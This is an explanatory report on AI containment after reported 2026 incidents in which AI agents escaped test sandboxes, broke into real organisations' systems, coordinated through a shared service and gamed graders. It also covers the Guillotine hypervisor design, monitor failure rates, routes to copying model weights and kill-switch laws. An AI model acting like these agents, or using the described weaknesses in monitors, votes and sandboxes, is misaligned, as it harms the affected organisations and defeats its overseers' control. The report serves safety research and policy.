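OpenAI set the range of dates, and the investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report beyond the basic terms of the work, although the investigators say that it took out nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The 100-fold reduction and the day's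 warning therefore rest on OpenAI's word. (OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the incident.)

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several of its errors and thought it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

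### The tests that were never offline

Irregular is a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers. In some of its tests, the developers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online, and some of the models broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the connection. OpenAI (2026) reported a case from Irregular's tests on 4 August and said that it "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape". Semafor reports that a Meta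 model was also involved, and Raftari describes three cases with Google's Gemini.

The models defeated OpenAI's sandbox. In Irregular's case, everybody involved believed in a safeguard that was never there. The test machine had an open internet connection, so a stronger hypervisor or a mathematically proven kernel would have made no difference. Somebody could probably have found the problem in a few minutes by trying to load a public web page from inside the test.

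The mistaken belief that the models were isolated also weakened another safeguard, the models' own judgement. Because the models had been told that they were offline, they assumed that the real systems they came across were part of the exercise. One fictional target company even had the same name as a real website. This is a common-cause failure, since one wrong assumption about the network disabled both the isolation and the restraint that a model might have shown towards a real company.

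The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected this early on but then convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. It considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims don't match what its developers intended. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to Raftari, it later identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal as alignment problems in these cases.

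Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It was hard to find because hacking tests are expected to produce a lot of suspicious activity. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

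Anthropic's first review for further cases missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute had a different problem with a test that it had deliberately connected to the internet so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed which networks the models were allowed to attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI says that the institute identified 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

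Nobody can tell from these cases how often containment fails. Booth reports that California and New York laws require a company to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known cases came close to these thresholds, so the public record depends largely on what companies chose to reveal.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced a long list of changes in August. Some were already in place and others were still in development:

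- Untrusted code from models has to run in isolated virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another, independent set around the whole cluster of computers. The aim is that no single compromise should open the internet or other internal networks.
- Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI has also removed the shared software service from this research environment.
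- Chain-of-thought monitoring is compulsory for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- Serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a person.
- Clearer rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.
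- OpenAI's own models will regularly attack its defences to look for gaps.
- Training will reward models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, for staying within their permissions, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI also paused part of its training while it made these changes. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

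The 30-minute rule may prove the most valuable of these, and it needs no new technology. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to people. The rule will work only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't dismiss them out of habit.

The aim of withstanding any single compromise is also sound, but the July agents had already combined several flaws. The second set of network controls adds less protection if it shares software, passwords or administrators with the first. OpenAI calls the two sets independent, but the outside investigators did not examine them.

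### Better walls or better motives

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, thinks the containment was poor from the start. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that an environment was never truly sealed if models inside it could reach a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit nuclear plants, which often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet. By that standard, OpenAI had not yet tried serious containment, so its failure shows little about whether such containment would work.

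In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra expects agents to be much more capable in six months and, if their motives haven't changed, to search just as hard for holes. Cotra wants research and enforced common standards that would produce models that don't want to cheat on tests. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the incident as a major warning shot that might be the last.

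OpenAI's data give some support to the argument about motives. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more common during an earlier training run, in which successful cheating sometimes earned a reward. In July the agents worked out the answers within hours but kept going for days because they believed that the grading program would check for proof of an honest solution, although OpenAI's version of the test did not.

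Motives are hard to rely on as a safeguard. Some agents read the others' messages, decided the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others had the same doubts but took part anyway. Training most agents to behave well is worthwhile, but OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, and a small fraction was enough to carry out the attack.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cotra objects to relying on hardening alone. Her objection is strongest against software barriers, because a more capable model can find more of the remaining holes. In the virtual-machine tests described earlier, the barrier with less code held up better. The objection is much weaker against physical disconnection. A developer could copy the software that a test needs onto disconnected machines and accept a less realistic test. But physical separation takes discipline, since a computer worm got into even the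 Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

Khlaaf's remedy is hardest to apply after testing, because customers want models that can send email, change files and load code, and a disconnected model can do little of that. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for preparation for advanced AI, told Booth that developers should strengthen containment but also prepare for a time when even the best practice isn't good enough.

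METR's October review of Anthropic suggests that safeguards were not the main protection there either. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own aims. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

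Limited capability is an odd safeguard because the company tries to make each new model more capable. The review is also fairly light. Its three authors relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review also isn't independent support for Cotra, who works at METR too.

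## What would a full layered design for a hostile AI contain?

The year before these incidents, three computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton proposed much heavier safeguards in *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which describes a complete system for running an AI model that may be trying to escape. The system has four layers: special processors, a small hypervisor, switches that can disconnect or destroy the machines, and laws that make companies use the other three. Nobody has built it, but it is the most detailed proposal of its kind and combines most of the safeguards that the tank's owners have considered.

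The paper's adversary is a trained model already in use. It may study its sandbox to find a way out, cooperate with other models, or talk a technician into changing the hardware. Mickens and colleagues want safeguards outside the model because a model can pretend to behave well during training and act differently afterwards. Their design doesn't cover training, where some of OpenAI's earlier incidents took place.

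Researchers had discussed "boxing" an AI for years. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy treated the box as a place to test a model whose aims nobody knows yet, and set out what the box would need. Unlike an oracle, a model in Guillotine may use networks, databases and industrial machinery, as long as something checks every exchange. Mickens and colleagues believe they were the first to work out what confinement would require of the actual parts of a computer.

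### Separate processors

An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it contains, and attacks like Spectre exploit that sharing. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores (the units of a processor that run programs), with separate caches and memory. No wire runs from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor is wired to the model's hardware so that it can pause a model core, read and change the model's memory, run the core one instruction at a time or turn it off.

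The hypervisor also fixes which parts of memory the model's cores may run as code. This is meant to keep the model from rewriting itself to become more capable. It may not be enough, because programs called interpreters carry out instructions stored as ordinary data, so a model with access to one could run new programs without adding any machine code. Removing every interpreter would close that gap, but many owners want a model that can write and run software.

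The model reaches everything else through channels that the paper calls ports. To use one, it writes a request into a small area of memory shared with the hypervisor, then signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor reads the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and puts the result in the same area. It can log every exchange, and the hardware limits how often the model can signal, so a flood of requests can't keep the hypervisor busy. Each port is a capability, like the ones Hardy proposed for the compiler, so the model can use only the devices it has been given.

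A mistake in the code that reads these requests could still let the model into the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues therefore want developers to prove the hypervisor correct, as seL4's developers did for their kernel. The proof should be easier than for an ordinary hypervisor because this one doesn't have to divide one processor among many programs. But the model can still measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer, so at least one timing channel of the kind Lampson described would probably remain.

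The hypervisor also identifies itself to every computer it contacts as running a potentially dangerous AI, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors so that confined models can't improve each other. This refusal blocks only direct connections, so two models could still leave messages on a third computer that both are allowed to use, much as OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software service.

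Before anyone loads a model, a control console checks cryptographically that the processors and the hypervisor are genuine. People also have to inspect the machines from time to time for signs of tampering and for any extra hardware that the model may have persuaded somebody to install.

### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine can hold a model at any of six levels:

1. **Standard:** The model can use its ports, subject to the hypervisor's checks.
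2. **Probation:** The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
3. **Severed:** The model can't use any port, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine it.
4. **Offline:** All the cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. **Decapitation:** The switches damage the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
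6. **Immolation:** Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or something similar destroys the cores, the cables and the building's other equipment.

The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level without approval, but it can never move the model to a looser one. If the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks, it goes offline.

The hypervisor and the control console also send each other a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If either stops receiving it, the system goes offline, so an attacker who cuts the line or disables the console shuts the model down instead of freeing it. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, since the model may run only while the signal continues. But the heartbeat can't be used to detect that the model has taken over the hypervisor, because a compromised hypervisor can keep sending it. A faulty cable will also cause a shutdown, so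 anything important that relies on the model needs a backup.

Levels 4 to 6 use physical kill switches. In a data centre, the switch has to cut off the backup batteries and generators as well as the public grid, because the backups would otherwise keep the machines running.

These switches are less independent than the tank's thermal cut-out. The cut-out responds directly to heat, but Guillotine's kill switches need a command from the console, which relies on the hypervisor, a detector or a person to detect trouble. The exhaust valves at Natanz had the same weakness. A large manual breaker in the power line would help, as long as someone on site had the authority to pull it.

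### Seven administrators

The seven administrators can also change the isolation level by voting at the console. Five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it.

Mickens and colleagues give no probabilities for this scheme, but they are easy to calculate. Suppose that the model has corrupted each administrator with probability 0.1, whether by bribery, threats or deception, and that these events are independent. There are 21 ways to choose five people out of seven, so the chance that exactly five are corrupt is

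21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² = 0.00017

Adding the small chances that six or all seven are corrupt gives a probability of about 0.00018, or one in 5,700, that the model controls enough votes to free itself.

Three corrupt administrators are enough to cause a wrongful shutdown. The chance that none is corrupt is 0.478, that exactly one is corrupt 0.372, and that exactly two are 0.124. These add up to 0.974, so the chance of three or more is 0.026, or about one in 39.

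A wrongful shutdown is therefore about 150 times as likely as a wrongful release. If a simple majority of four decided both questions, each mistake would have a probability of 0.0027. Guillotine's thresholds make a wrongful release 15 times less likely than that and a wrongful shutdown more than nine times as likely. This trade-off makes sense for a dangerous model because an unnecessary shutdown usually wastes only money and time, while a release may be impossible to undo.

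The trade-off is much worse at the last two levels. The same voting rule applies there, so three corrupt or panicking administrators could burn down a data centre. It would be safer to let three people take the system offline but require at least five to destroy it.

Three administrators who wrongly shut the model down can also keep it down, because loosening the isolation takes five votes and only four other administrators remain. To block a needed shutdown, the model would have to corrupt five of the seven, leaving only two who could vote for it. A needed shutdown could also be delayed because too few administrators respond. If each has a 50% chance of answering a call at three in the morning, there is a 23% chance that fewer than three will answer. In that case, it helps that the hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself.

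All these figures assume the model has to corrupt the administrators one at a time. Suppose a single deception, such as a convincing report that the latest alarm was a software bug, also has a 1% chance of fooling all seven. The chance of a wrongful release is then about 0.0102, nearly 60 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared deception. Hiring more administrators wouldn't reduce that part. The same deception would also stop anyone from voting to tighten the isolation, because all seven would believe the model was safe.

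Mickens and colleagues say only that the votes protect against a model that has corrupted some of the administrators. The owners could give the administrators different sources of information, so that the model is less likely to deceive them all. One might read the network traffic from an independent instrument, another might work in a different city, and a third might never see anything the model has written. They should also decide separately before they confer, or the most persuasive administrator may sway the others' votes.

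### The missing detector

Guillotine needs a detector to recognise when a model is misbehaving, but Mickens and colleagues deliberately leave its design unspecified. They treat it as a black box that receives the hypervisor's observations and returns a verdict. The methods they list as suitable include screening the model's inputs, removing dangerous material from its outputs, and interrupting patterns of internal activity that researchers associate with harm. They say the best method depends on the model.

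Existing detectors are far from reliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of the monitoring that Anthropic used for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. Running it repeatedly therefore helps only with the 12 it sometimes caught. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

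If the detector misses an attack, the model stays at the standard level, and the stricter levels don't help unless a person notices the attack. The separate processors would still keep the model out of the hypervisor's memory, but the model could do harm through its permitted ports, just as the tank's scheduler could do harm within its permitted range.

Guillotine would also be expensive. It needs new processors, and every request to the graphics chips that do most of a model's calculations has to pass through the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues accept that this raises the cost of running a model but don't estimate by how much. Their legal layer is meant to overcome companies' reluctance to pay that cost. Regulators would require the most dangerous models to run on Guillotine, check remotely that they did, and send inspectors to examine the kill switches. Companies that complied would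 get a "safe harbour", meaning less legal liability if their model caused harm anyway.

Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, valued Guillotine as a way to enforce AI safety policies, many of which lack robust technical backing. One reader of his blog objected that people can't secure computers even against human hackers, and that an AI this dangerous shouldn't be near other electronics at all. Another compared Guillotine to a blowout preventer, a fairly reliable device that seals an oil well when it gets out of control. A third expected that people would eventually be too lazy to run the containment system and would hand the job to the AI inside it. That worry is reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI models to monitor AI models, at least partly because no human could read so much output.

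### Copies that no switch can reach

A kill switch stops only the machines it is connected to. If a copy of the model is already running in another country, flooding the original data centre will not stop that copy. Even without an escape, there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios points out, because a large model usually runs on many computers at once.

Guillotine can do more to prevent copies than to deal with them once they exist. A model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. All of it could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. If the hypervisor limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same transfer would take 75 days. Compression might cut that to a few weeks, which would still give people much longer to notice. A limit this tight would suit a model that sends text or temperature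 settings, but not one that produces video. It also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a hard drive, or a company from publishing them.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It considers an extreme case in which copies of an AI have spread around the world, or soon will, and the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government.

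The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and many data centres may have similar protection. The pulses would probably damage the power grid more than the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

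The second is to shut down the internet. One way would be to turn off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the servers' information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks would be more effective, but most of the world's largest network companies would have to cooperate. Cutting cables would be slower still, because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. A successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove each copy without using the internet.

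The third is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. A program sent to hunt the rogue AI might have to be just as independent to win, in which case people could lose control of it too. Its advantage would be that its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

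Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre, noting that these would probably be better wherever people know where the AI is running. The study is therefore not evidence against Guillotine's kill switches, but it suggests that they have to work before the AI escapes, because the alternatives afterwards are poor.

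In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed putting the switch in AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. This resembles Guillotine's heartbeat on a much larger scale, because a stolen copy of an AI would stop when its chips' licences ran out, even if nobody knew where the chips were. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against determined attackers. Every country with access to such chips would also have to take part, and the scheme wouldn't affect chips already sold without the mechanism.

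### What European law asks for

No law requires anything like Guillotine, but parts of it appear in some laws and bills. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires such systems to be robust, which can be achieved through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The article also requires protection against outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves.

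A system counts as high-risk because of its use, for example as a safety component in a water or electricity supply. Under the Act, these duties were to begin in August 2026 for most such systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for many of those systems.

These articles require much less than independence. Article 14 doesn't require the stop button to work without the software it stops, so an on-screen button might be enough. Article 15's security rules cover unauthorised third parties but not a model that pursues its own aim. Mickens and colleagues would build on a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and lets the Commission demand technical documents and source code from their developers. Inspectors could use those to check that a model was built to run on Guillotine.

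### The American kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or switching to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

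If the department found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Ignoring it could cost up to $20 million a day. Incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage from behaviour that nobody intended. They also include a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with its own shutdown, so the department could act before anybody was hurt.

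The company would also have to preserve the model's weights so that investigators could find out what went wrong. Preserving them would rule out Guillotine's last level unless the company kept a copy somewhere else, which it would also have to guard.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu argues that the government has no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article reposted on his website, adds that a person who had done what OpenAI's models did would face criminal charges, and that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government to help build the tools to pace AI development deliberately.

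The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It covers companies that sell access to a model that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop and brought in at least $500 million the year before. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left their controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill may fit the attack poorly because the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement.

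The bill also does little about copies of a model, because a company can stop its own servers but not weights that somebody has stolen or that it has published. Lieu seems to have mainly closed models in mind, since he justifies the urgency by saying that advanced models with closed weights are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

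In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the end of the year.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred promises to legislation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies agreed in December:

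- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the approach as working with companies instead of regulating them. Cooperation has the advantage of speed, since the companies agreed to dates within about ten weeks of signing, while the kill switch bill had spent four months in committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was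 more critical of the terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The safety team, the auditor and the board committee can share a weakness as easily as three layers of software can. The company pays all of them and supplies most of what they know. If the company wrongly believes that its test machines are offline, as Anthropic and Irregular did, all three may approve the same mistaken report. An auditor who tested the connection directly wouldn't have to rely on that report, so it matters a great deal whether auditors have access to the equipment.
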